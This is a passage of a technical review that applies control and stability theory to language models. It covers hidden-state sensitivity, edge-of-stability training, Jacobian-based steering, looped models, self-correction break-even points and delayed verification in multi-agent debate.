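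The two studies used different models and also measured sensitivity differently. Li and colleagues changed one number in the hidden state and compared that change with the change in each number one layer later, illustrating the result with the input "Cats are animals". With this method, growth can be mistaken for damping. If a change of 0.01 in one number becomes a change of 0.001 in each of 5,120 numbers, every individual change is smaller, but the total change (the Euclidean length) is about seven times larger. Jaca and colleagues measured the total change, on more inputs and in two models, so their profile is better supported.

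Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5% of activations to zero, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by over 20%. They interpreted this as sensitivity to initial conditions, a hallmark of chaos. But they zeroed activations at every layer, which is closer to damaging the model than to slightly changing its initial state.

Even within one study, the choice of measure affects the result. Jaca and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, had the greatest capacity to stretch a change near the end of the network, but the actual disturbance shrank there.

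### From layers to generated text

Jaca and colleagues could not find a reliable exponent across generated tokens. They slightly changed a prompt's internal representation and had the model always choose its top-scoring token. In about 90% of the pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged. A smooth exponential fits this jump poorly, so the researchers suggest counting the tokens until the first difference instead.

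Islam and colleagues' results help explain the jumps. On ordinary prompts, their tiny nudges barely changed the top token's lead over the runner-up. When they constructed a near-tie between two tokens and tried a grid of nudges no larger than 10^−8, about 16% of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens. Tiny errors therefore matter mainly at near-ties, and a longer text is more likely to reach one. Islam and colleagues also attribute failure rates of 23% to 31% in multi-agent systems to rounding, but they did not run any such system.

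Jaca and colleagues varied how far back the model could look. With very short windows the texts diverged almost at once, and with long windows they diverged later. With some windows in between, they never diverged, because the model produced enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt out of the window. The same weights can therefore look stable or unstable depending on the window's length, which developers often change between releases.

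### Training at the edge of stability

Training offers a sharper test of classical stability theory, because the theory predicts a specific threshold. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error. Near a minimum, along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, the distance q from the minimum follows

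q(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)·q(t),

where η is the step size. This is the thermostat again, with ηλ as the gain. The theory predicts that training will diverge if the curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that neural networks do not behave this way. As Farid recounts, they trained networks on the full dataset at every step and tracked the sharpness, the curvature in the steepest direction. Sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there while the loss kept falling unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

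The linear theory goes wrong because it assumes the curvature is fixed. Damian and colleagues proposed in 2022 that training tends to increase the sharpness, but large swings across the valley push it back down. As a rough illustration, suppose the gain rises by 0.01 at every step and falls by the square of the error. Start with a gain of 2.1 and an error of 0.1. The error swings from side to side, and by step 9 it has grown to 0.19 and the gain has dropped just below 2. The swings then shrink, the gain bottoms out at about 1.87, and by step 35 the gain is above 2 again, with an error of 0.02. If the gain had stayed at 2.1, the error would have reached 2.8 by then.

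In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described the whole regime with an equation they call a central flow, which tracks the smooth path left after averaging out the swings. It keeps the sharpness at 2/η and predicts the loss curves of real networks. Researchers could again predict behavior at the threshold mathematically once they let the curvature respond to training.

Farid tested the regime in a transformer with a single block, across 56 step sizes and three random seeds. In the 144 runs that trained successfully, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times the threshold, with a median of 1.07. Farid examined 26 runs more closely and found that between two and six directions had curvature above the threshold at once, which the one-direction explanation does not cover. However, the average curvature along the path that training took was within 0.2% of 2/η.

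Training still failed when the step size was large enough, but there was no sharp threshold. With one seed, training diverged at a step size of 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47. Using 2/η as an alarm would have stopped nearly every successful run, and finding a safe step size by experiment did not guarantee that all smaller ones were safe.

### Where linear models have worked

Linear approximations have also had successes. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested whether a layer responds to small changes in much the same way across prompts. If so, an engineer can calculate a controller once and reuse it. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they compared 50 Jacobians using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Early and late layers scored about 0.8 on unrelated prompts, and middle layers scored lower. On related prompts,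 the middle layers scored about 0.5. They report consistent results in other models.

The score compares the directions in which a layer's output moves but ignores which inputs cause the movement. Two layers could therefore score 1 even if the same small change in input moved their outputs in different directions. This makes the controller's performance a useful second test. Skifstad and colleagues used the controller to reduce toxic text and compared it with a simpler feedback controller that does not use Jacobians.

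| Model | Toxic outputs, no steering | Simple feedback | Feedback using Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |

The linear approximation clearly helped in the three smaller models. In the largest, its advantage was no larger than the variation between runs, although it scored 84.7 against 78.5 for simple feedback on a test of truthful and informative answers. This is good evidence that the approximation is useful across a wide range of model sizes. But each model has its own Jacobians, so an engineer has to calculate a new controller for each one.

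Another success comes from looped models, which pass their hidden state through the same block of layers several times. They can do more computation without more parameters, but training them often fails because the hidden state explodes. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, wrote each pass as

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e),

where h is the hidden state, e is the processed input, A and B are matrices, and R contains the attention and other nonlinear operations. If R is left out, classical theory applies, and the loop is stable when the spectral radius of A (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1. In their experiments, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, and those that converged had stayed below 1.

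Their design, Parcae, makes A a diagonal matrix whose entries always lie between 0 and 1. A standard looped model trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, whereas Parcae trained at all five. When Prairie and colleagues converted a 140-million-parameter transformer into a looped model, training diverged until they added the constraint. They also trained a Parcae model with 1.3 billion parameters that outperformed an ordinary transformer of the same size.

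This constraint holds for every model built this way, whatever its size or training data, so it needs no new measurement when the model changes. However, it covers only part of the loop. If A is 0.9 and R adds 0.3·h, the state grows by 20% on every pass even though A is below 1. Late in large training runs, Prairie and colleagues also saw sudden jumps in the loss, which they fixed by normalizing the input. Parcae's stability is therefore an experimental result that linear theory helped to find but does not guarantee.

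### Stable but wrong

Even a perfect stability measurement would not show whether the model has settled on something good. A model can, for example, settle into repeating a phrase. When Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M always choose the most likely token, each ended in such a loop on 37 of 40 prompts.

The loops also become harder to leave as they repeat. At a sampling temperature T, which sets how random the choice is, a token whose score is Δ below the top token's is e^(−Δ/T) times as likely to be chosen as the top token. In GPT-2, the smallest gap between the top two scores within a repetition had a median of 0.36 in the second repetition and 2.33 in the sixth. At a temperature of 0.5, a gap of 0.36 makes the second-ranked token about half as likely as the repeated token, and a gap of 2.33 makes it about 1% as likely.

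A useless state was more stable in larger Pythia models. The temperature at which a model had an even chance of escaping it within 16 repetitions rose from 0.43 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.64 for the one-billion-parameter model.

False beliefs are harder to spot than repeated phrases. In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) tested the common idea that a model's confident errors are fragile and a small disturbance would expose them. Okutomi added random noise to the inputs of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how far their final hidden states moved. If the idea were right, the states should have moved further when the models were confidently wrong than when they were confidently right.

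| Model | Extra movement on confidently wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.2% | −2.8% to +7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +6.1% | −1.0% to +13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.4% | −5.9% to +6.9% |

Okutomi treated differences of up to 10% as negligible. By that standard, right and wrong answers were equally stable in Llama and Qwen, and the DeepSeek result was inconclusive. A monitor that flagged answers for this kind of sensitivity would probably have flagged right and wrong ones at similar rates.

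The experiment may have sorted the answers poorly. Its methods section describes confidence ratings only from a different model, GPT-4.1 mini. If those ratings determined the groups, the tested model might have answered some of the "wrong" questions correctly, which could hide a real difference between the groups. Random noise is also a mild test, and a good counterargument might change false answers more easily than true ones.

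Asking the three models to check themselves made their hidden states less sensitive overall, but Okutomi cautions that lower sensitivity does not necessarily correct wrong answers. In a separate test on GPT-4.1 mini, a self-critical prompt that let the model decline to answer cut confident errors from 21.1% of all questions to 6.4%. With this prompt, the model answered only 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 67.4%, compared with 63.9% when it had to answer every question.

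## Does repeated self-correction have a stability threshold?

When a model revises its own answers, it fixes wrong ones at the correction rate *c* and breaks right ones at the corruption rate *g*. If a fraction p(t) of the answers is right after t rounds, then after the next round

p(t+1) = (1 − g)·p(t) + c·(1 − p(t)).

The first term counts the right answers that survive the revision, and the second counts the wrong answers that it fixes.

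### Two rates and one fixed point

Accuracy stops changing when a round breaks as many answers as it fixes. This happens at the fixed point p* = c/(c + g). Subtracting p* from both sides of the equation gives

p(t+1) − p* = (1 − c − g)·(p(t) − p*),

so each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and the fixed point by 1 − c − g. This is the undelayed thermostat again, with c + g as the gain.

Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 2% of right ones. Accuracy then has a fixed point at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or 93.75%, and each round multiplies the distance from that point by 0.68. The table follows two models with these rates.

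| Round | Model starting at 75% | Model starting at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 85.1% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 94.2% |

The same revision step helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one. Out of 100 answers, the stronger model gets only 3 wrong. Revision corrects 30% of those, a gain of 0.9 of an answer, but makes 2% of the 97 right ones wrong, a loss of 1.9.

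Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same model in different notation. Their formula for accuracy after t rounds is

Acc(t) = Upp − α^t·(Upp − Acc(0)).

The paper measures a confidence level and a critique score, which are 1 − g and c in the notation used here. Its upper bound, Upp, is c/(c + g), and its α is 1 − c − g. Upp is an upper bound only for a model that starts below it. The model that starts at 97% is already above Upp, so for that model it is a lower bound.

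### A break-even point

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, turn the two rates into a rule for when to revise: iterate only when

c/g > p/(1 − p).

They call this a stability threshold. Rearranging it gives p < c/(c + g), so the rule amounts to checking whether accuracy is below the fixed point. The loop converges from either side. Because c and g are both probabilities, the gain c + g always lies between 0 and 2, which is the range where the undelayed thermostat is stable. Only the two extremes fail to converge. If both rates are 0, nothing ever changes, and if both are 1, every answer flips in every round. (Each revision here works on the latest answer, so the model leaves out the delays that arise when several agents check one another.)

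A model that fails Liu and Meng's rule is therefore in a stable loop that converges on a lower accuracy than it started with. "Break-even point" would be a better name than "stability threshold", and the difference affects the choice of remedy. An engineer can often stabilize an unstable loop by lowering the gain. Here, halving both rates would leave the fixed point at 93.75% and only slow the decline. To stop the decline, a developer has to raise the ratio of corrections to corruptions or stop revising.

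### How low the corruption rate has to be

Liu and Meng tested their rule on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (competition problems) and StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning). Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. The abstract gives the number of models as seven, but these results cover eight. Liu and Meng report that a corruption rate of about 0.5% cleanly separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not.

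They also changed the prompt so that GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer before revising it. Its corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between models, because only the prompt changed. A corruption rate of 2% can lower the score by at most 2 points per round, so if the rate was constant, the original loss must have built up over at least four rounds.

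The 0.5% boundary can't be general, because the break-even corruption rate in the two-state model depends on accuracy. It is c(1 − p)/p, where p is the model's accuracy and c is the share of its errors that it fixes. If a model fixes 10% of its errors, break-even is at 0.53% when the model is right 95% of the time, which is close to Liu and Meng's figure, and at 10% when it is right half the time.

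Other experiments confirm that models can gain accuracy with much higher corruption rates. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the number of corrections and corruptions for 29 open-weight models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) does the same for five newer models, most of them proprietary. The table shows some of their results and the fixed point implied by each pair of rates. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about short passages, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

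| Model and test | Accuracy before | c | g | Fixed point | Accuracy after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 18.6% | 51.5% | 26.5% | 23.5% |

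Gemini lost more than half of its right answers but still gained 7 points because it had many more wrong answers to fix. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the right answers it lost were probably lucky guesses. The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors, and the larger one had a much lower corruption rate, yet only the larger one lost accuracy. They took different tests, so the comparison can't show the effect of size, but it shows how much starting accuracy matters. The fixed points are extrapolated from a single revision.

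*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) reports a similar case. Self-Refine, a standard method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, changed 4.5% of right answers to wrong ones and corrected 17.3% of wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 8.1 points, to 50.3%.

A loop with a corruption rate of zero may still not be useful. In one of Zhang's runs on GSM8K, Olmo-3-7B broke none of its 533 right answers but also fixed none of its wrong ones, because the procedure kept the original answer unless the model's output clearly indicated a change, which it almost never did. GPT-4o-mini gained only 0.2 points with the verify-first prompt, which suggests a similar problem. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent the damage, but that real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

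### Whether the rates stay constant

The fixed point predicts a loop's final accuracy only if c and g stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues tested this with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets. They estimated c and g from one round of revision, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and plotted the predictions against the measured accuracies. They report that the two matched closely and that accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. When they changed the initial accuracy, the loop still converged to the same value, as the formula predicts.

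This is good support for the theory in the setting they tested, though they judged the fit by comparing curves, and the first round is a weak test because they estimated the rates from it. The setting also favours constant rates, because they asked the same question each round and showed the model only its latest answer, so nothing accumulated in the prompt. They caution that real self-correction can be much more complex than their theory.

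The correction rate can drop over repeated rounds as the easy errors run out, even if the model's chance of fixing each particular error stays the same. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. It has an even chance of fixing each of 50 of them in any round, can never fix the other 50, and never breaks a right answer. The first round fixes 25, so the measured correction rate is 25%. After five rounds, about 52 wrong answers would be left, and the number would never fall below 50. If the correction rate had stayed at 25%, about 24 would be left after five rounds, and eventually none.

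*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) shows this pattern in programming experiments where GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair their own programs over ten attempts. The first attempt produced 53% of the total improvement. A model was 36 times more likely to fix a failed program if it had already solved the same task in another try. In 38% to 49% of the cases that were never fixed, the model repeated the same wrong program ten times.

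The corruption rate can change too. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models check their answers and revise those they marked wrong. Over successive rounds, the models marked fewer of the right answers still in the loop as right. Part of this decline is probably a selection effect, since a right answer stays in the loop only if the model has already marked it wrong. Whatever the cause, the right answers still in the loop were at greater risk of being changed to wrong ones.

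The two-state model also implies that the starting point does not affect where the loop ends up. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested something close to this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repeatedly look for bugs in 800 short programs and rewrite them. Among programs that started out broken, each round of rewriting fixed 10.1% of the broken versions and broke 7.3% of the working ones. Among programs that started out working, each round fixed 4.0% of the broken versions and broke 16.5% of the working ones. The first pair of rates implies a fixed point of 58% working programs, and the second pair implies about 20%. A single pair of rates cannot describe both groups, so the result of the next revision must depend on something besides whether the program currently works, such as the difficulty of the task.

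Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, object that Yang and colleagues' formula cannot describe accuracy that rises to a peak and then falls. They are right when c + g is below 1, but their own equation is identical, so it can't produce a peak with constant rates either. A peak requires the rates to change. For example, if the easy errors run out while corruption continues at the same rate, the fixed point can drop below the current accuracy.

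### How tasks and prompts change the rates

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich tested whether rates measured on one set of problems predict accuracy on another. A model solved arithmetic problems on its own, then solved them again after reading a solution from either a copy of itself or a different model. Reitich used two batches of problems to estimate separate rates for each of five levels of nesting, then used those rates to predict accuracy on a third batch. The predictions were off by an average of 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points when the solution came from a copy, and 2.7 to 5.1 points when it came from a different model.

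Predictions became less accurate when the mix of problems changed. With Llama 3.2 helping Mistral, a single pair of rates for all levels predicted overall accuracy to within 0.8 points on average when the new batch had the same mix. When all the problems came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. The small error on the original mix was partly luck, because overestimates at some levels cancelled underestimates at others.

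Swapping the two models' roles changed the rates far more. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, lowering its accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

In a programming experiment, Reitich asked Llama to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that Mistral had written to help, Llama broke 100. The model, tasks, programs and core instruction were the same both times. Because all of the programs worked at the start, the experiment could not show whether the extra material would have helped to fix broken ones.

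The wording of the revision instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and instructions that pushed harder for a change added more corruptions than corrections.

A final experiment in *Correction and Corruption* chained two different steps. Mistral revised its answers with Llama's help, and then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked and corrected them. Reitich predicted the final accuracy by combining the rates of the two steps, assuming that the second step's results depend only on whether the answers it receives are right. With one set of rates for all tasks, the prediction was off by up to 12 points for some types of problem. Using separate rates for each type cut the largest error to about 6 points.

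Reitich concludes that correction and corruption rates depend on the combination of model, prompt, tasks and scoring rule, and are "not fixed properties of a model". A developer who replaces the model, or even just edits the prompt, has to measure them again.

### Whether stronger models fix fewer of their errors

Greater capability may also lower c itself, which the example of two models with identical rates leaves out. According to the error-depth hypothesis in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the errors that stronger models still make are deeper ones, such as misreading the problem.

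The evidence comes from 500 harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek answered 94% of them correctly and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%). DeepSeek made so few errors that its true correction rate could be between 6% and 35%, a range that includes the other two models' results. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The models classified their own errors, and nobody checked their labels against human judgements.

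Results from repeated attempts fit the hypothesis somewhat better. If the correction rate stayed constant, three rounds would fix about 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude's and 42% of DeepSeek's. In up to three rounds of checking and solving again, the models fixed 68%, 61% and 20%. The constant-rate estimates are roughly right for the two weaker models but twice the observed figure for DeepSeek, the strongest, as they would be if most of DeepSeek's remaining errors were deep. The comparison is only rough because the repeated procedure used different prompts from the single revision.

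Newer models show no consistent pattern. Gemini Pro was the most accurate of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested. On the open-ended questions in a hard reasoning benchmark, it fixed about 9% of its errors, compared with 14% to 24% for the other four. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, it fixed all of its few errors, while the others fixed between 50% and 74%. They also found that self-correction generally helped more on tasks where answers were easier to verify. Whether a stronger model has a lower correction rate therefore seems to depend on the task, so a developer can't assume that c will rise or fall with a better model.

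### Overshoot and oscillation

Average accuracy can settle while individual answers keep changing. At the fixed point of 93.75% in the earlier example, each round still fixes about 19 answers in every 1,000 and breaks about 19 others. *CyberCorrect* uses measures that track individual answers. After each revision, its system estimates the severity of the remaining errors on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing several attempts at the problem, asking the model how confident it is, and checking each step of the reasoning. A task counts as an overshoot if a correction raises this score by more than 0.1, and as an oscillation if the answer changes and then changes back.

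With GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, CyberCorrect had an overshoot rate of 8.2% and an oscillation rate of 3.6%. Simply asking the model to reconsider gave rates of 22.7% and 14.5%. Final accuracy was 79.8% with CyberCorrect, 61.2% with the simple request, and 58.4% with no correction.

In CyberCorrect, overshoot means a rise in an estimated score, whereas a thermostat overshoots when it takes the room past its set point. On a sample of 100 tasks, the score had a correlation of 0.71 with human judgements of severity. The system also undoes any correction that raises this score by more than 0.1, so a low overshoot rate is partly built in. Accuracy is a fairer test of the undo step, and removing that step lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The researchers describe their work as mainly an engineering framework that borrows control theory's vocabulary, without formal proofs of stability or convergence.

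CyberCorrect stops after at most three rounds, so it cannot reveal long cycles. Wang-Lin and colleagues ran their bug-fixing loops for longer and found that many never settled. The model made a change, later reversed it, and then made it again. Some loops alternated forever between a working program and a broken one. Cycles were more common and much longer when the model fixed one bug at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. The model saw only the current program, so it could not detect that it was repeating itself. CyberCorrect's check compares each answer with the one from two rounds before, which would catch an alternation between two programs but could miss a longer cycle.

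### When to stop revising one answer

The break-even rule also works for a single answer if p is the probability that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues estimate that probability by asking a verifier to judge the answer several times. Suppose the earlier rates apply, giving a fixed point of 93.75%, and the model is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After one acceptance, the answer has a 90% chance of being right, which is below the fixed point, so another revision should help on average. After two acceptances, the chance is 96%, which is above it, so the system should stop revising.

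The verifier's error rates affect how well the system can tell which side of the break-even point an answer is on, but not the break-even point. The calculation assumes that repeated judgements are independent, but a verifier that accepts a wrong answer once is more likely to accept it again. The calculation also assumes that accepted answers are as easy to fix or break as any others.

In a stress test on GSM8K, this method averaged only 0.72 repairs per problem, and its final accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of a loop that always made five. The margin is so large partly because repairs can turn many correct answers into wrong ones. In the worst case Wu and colleagues measured, a repair did this to about 94% of correct answers, so making almost no repairs would have beaten the loop.

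Zhang used a classifier to decide whether a model should revise its answer, based only on the first answer and the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it is unclear from the records whether every classifier was tested on data kept separate from its training data.

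## Do gain and delay limits predict how groups of language-model agents behave?

Agents that check one another face a delay that a single model revising its own latest answer does not. Du and Chan treat a language model's response time as a sensor or actuator delay, so engineers can analyze it with existing methods for delayed loops. Itkin's study of delayed verification, released in June 2026, tests whether such methods predict what groups of agents do. It contains an exact theorem, and the September revision withdraws several of the original claims about language models.

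### Splitting a group into separate loops

Let x and y be the errors of two agents, or how far each one's belief is from the truth. In every round, each agent closes a fraction h of the gap between itself and the other. Verification also subtracts *a* times the error that the agent had *d* rounds earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) + h·(y(t) − x(t)) − a·x(t−d)

y(t+1) = y(t) + h·(x(t) − y(t)) − a·y(t−d)

Each agent's next error depends on the other's, but adding and subtracting the equations separates them. The average error m and the disagreement s = x − y follow

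m(t+1) = m(t) − a·m(t−d)

s(t+1) = (1 − 2h)·s(t) − a·s(t−d).

The two agents' average follows the same equation as the delayed thermostat. Conversation reduces their disagreement but can't change the average, because one agent moves up by as much as the other moves down. If both agents are wrong in the same direction, only verification can correct the average.

A larger group splits in the same way into independent patterns of error, which engineers call modes. Each mode q follows

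q(t+1) = (1 − μ)·q(t) − a·q(t−d),

where μ is the share of the mode that conversation removes per round. The group is stable if every mode is stable. The split requires each agent to weigh a neighbour's view as heavily as the neighbour weighs its own, and it generally fails if some agents receive stronger corrections than others. Itkin cautions that the limits may not hold for one-way influence, such as a lead agent that instructs the rest.

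### How the ceiling falls with delay

The average error dies out exactly when

0 < a < 2·sin(π/(4d + 2)).

*Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) credits this limit to a 1976 paper by Levin and May in a population biology journal. At the limit, the error swings up and down without growing or shrinking, like the height of a rotating arm. If the arm turns through an angle θ per round, its tip moves 2·sin(θ/2) times the arm's length. The correction causes this movement and is *a* times the arm's length, so *a* = 2·sin(θ/2). The correction must also point opposite to where the arm pointed d rounds ago. The smallest angle that meets this condition is θ = π/(2d + 1), which gives the formula and a cycle of 4d + 2 rounds.

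| Delay in rounds | Highest stable gain | Length of the cycle at that gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 rounds |

With long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the ceiling on gain. A verifier that removes half of each error per round is safe with a delay of one or two rounds, but not five.

Conversation can raise the gain limit when the delay is two rounds or more. At a delay of two, a mode that loses half its size per round through conversation stays stable up to a gain of 0.78 instead of 0.618. The mode that conversation shrinks most slowly sets the limit for the group. If no agent always holds to the truth, that mode is the average error, which conversation does not shrink (μ = 0). Adding agents that always hold to the truth, which Itkin calls correctors, makes μ positive for every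 mode.

If the agents' messages to one another are delayed as long as the verification, the two gains add together. At a delay of two, a verification gain of 0.4 is safe alone, but a conversation gain of 0.3 raises the total to 0.7, which exceeds the limit of 0.618. Itkin's June version called equal delays the worst possible arrangement. The September version keeps the formula but says equal delays are not always the worst.

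Itkin also gives a rule for choosing which agents to make correctors. The rule guarantees at least 63% of the best possible reduction in one measure of the group's error. In a simulated network with three clusters of five agents, eight correctors chosen by the rule cut that measure from 9.1 to 2.3, while eight chosen at random cut it to 2.5. Itkin has not tried the rule on language models.

### A simulated group

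The theorem assumes that a correction is always proportional to the error. Itkin simulated a group of eight ordinary agents and a faulty one that kept adding a small bias, with a verifier whose strength levels off for large errors. With delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting oscillation began at 1.017 times the predicted gain. At a delay of two, each oscillation took 9.4 rounds, close to the predicted 9.7.

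The June version attributed the extra 1.7% to the levelling-off. But Itkin raised the gain in steps, and the September version says only that oscillation began within one step of the prediction. The agreement is good but unsurprising, because oscillation starts when errors are small, and the simulated verifier's response to small errors is almost exactly proportional. The simulation contained no language model, so it tests the mathematical approximation but not how real agents respond.

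### Agents told to follow a correction

In the next experiment, three language-model agents estimated quantities with known values. Code outside the models took each agent's current estimate, subtracted half of the error from some rounds earlier (the lag), and gave the agent the result as a suggestion. The prompt instructed the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers' estimates and to ignore anything else they knew. Itkin ran each of eight questions three times, for 24 runs per model at each lag.

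The table shows how many runs overshot, meaning the average estimate was clearly above the true value at one point and clearly below it at another.

| Model | Overshoot at lag 0 | Overshoot at lag 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0% | 58% |

The theory predicts this contrast. At a gain of 0.5, an obedient agent with fresh readings halves its error each round and never crosses the true value. With readings five rounds old, an agent that starts 1 unit too high is 2.25 units too low at round 7 and 4.6 units too high at round 17.

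However, a stable agent can also overshoot. At lag five, a gain of 0.2 is below the ceiling of 0.285, but the same agent would still swing to 0.6 units too low before settling. To find the ceiling in real agents, an experimenter would have to try gains on both sides of it and watch for many cycles. Itkin's table uses a single gain, and each run recorded 22 states, about one cycle. The results show that a long lag makes these agents swing past the truth, but not whether the swings would grow, persist or die out.

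The design also limits what the overshoot can show about verification. The code computed every correction from the equation, so the relation between error and correction was built into the experiment, and the agents only had to pass it on. A verifier that writes comments in ordinary language might produce a different relation, or no stable one.

The June version labelled the lags one and six, but Itkin later found that the code had used readings one round fresher than intended, so the true lags were zero and five. The main comparison still holds because a gain of 0.5 is stable at lags zero and one and unstable at lags five and six. However, the June version was wrong to treat a gain of 1.5 at the shorter lag as unstable. The ceiling is 1 at lag one but 2 at lag zero, so this setting is stable. An error of one round in the delay can therefore double the estimated ceiling when delays are short,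 but matters much less when they are long.

Itkin had also planned to analyze only the runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount. Two models had no such runs at lag zero, so the planned comparison was impossible for them. The September version therefore presents the comparison of all runs as exploratory. In five of the six models, the error varied more at the longer lag on every question.

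### Ordinary factual debate

A useful theory would predict what happens when agents argue about facts and a verifier replies in words. In June, Itkin reported that delay did not make such debates oscillate if the verifier had access to evidence. The explanation was that an answer can't be more than fully correct, so its error can reach zero but can't go below it.

The September version shows that this explanation is incomplete. If something keeps pushing the group away from the truth, the error can cycle without ever becoming negative. In one example, the error repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever. Itkin's debates included such a push, from agents that always defended a wrong answer.

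Itkin also withdrew the June version's interpretation of how well the equation's coefficients could be recovered from the debate records. That version had cited a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.24, but those figures measured how well a classifier sorted runs into stable and unstable ones, and the classifier had counted groups that stayed wrong as unstable. At lag zero, even unlimited data would give only the total strength of conversation and verification, because both act on the current error.

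In September, Itkin ran a larger study with 400 questions from two datasets, PsiloQA and TruthfulQA. Three agents debated each question alongside four that always gave a wrong answer, once with immediate verification and once with verification delayed by five rounds. Each debate lasted 48 states. The verifier was another copy of the same model, given a short passage of evidence.

Itkin compared the two delays using the standard deviation of the share of wrong agents over the last 24 states. But the agents could abstain, and an abstention is neither right nor wrong, so the result depends on how abstentions are counted. About 21% of the answers in those states had no score, and 94% of those were abstentions. Suppose two agents are always right and the third is right in 12 states and abstains in the other 12. The standard deviation is zero if its abstentions count as right and 0.17 if they count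 as wrong.

Itkin therefore calculated the smallest and largest effects possible across all ways of filling the gaps. Positive numbers mean more fluctuation with late verification.

| Dataset | Possible average effect, first scoring | After two further rounds of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | −0.31 to +0.31 | −0.21 to +0.21 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 to +0.42 | −0.14 to +0.13 |

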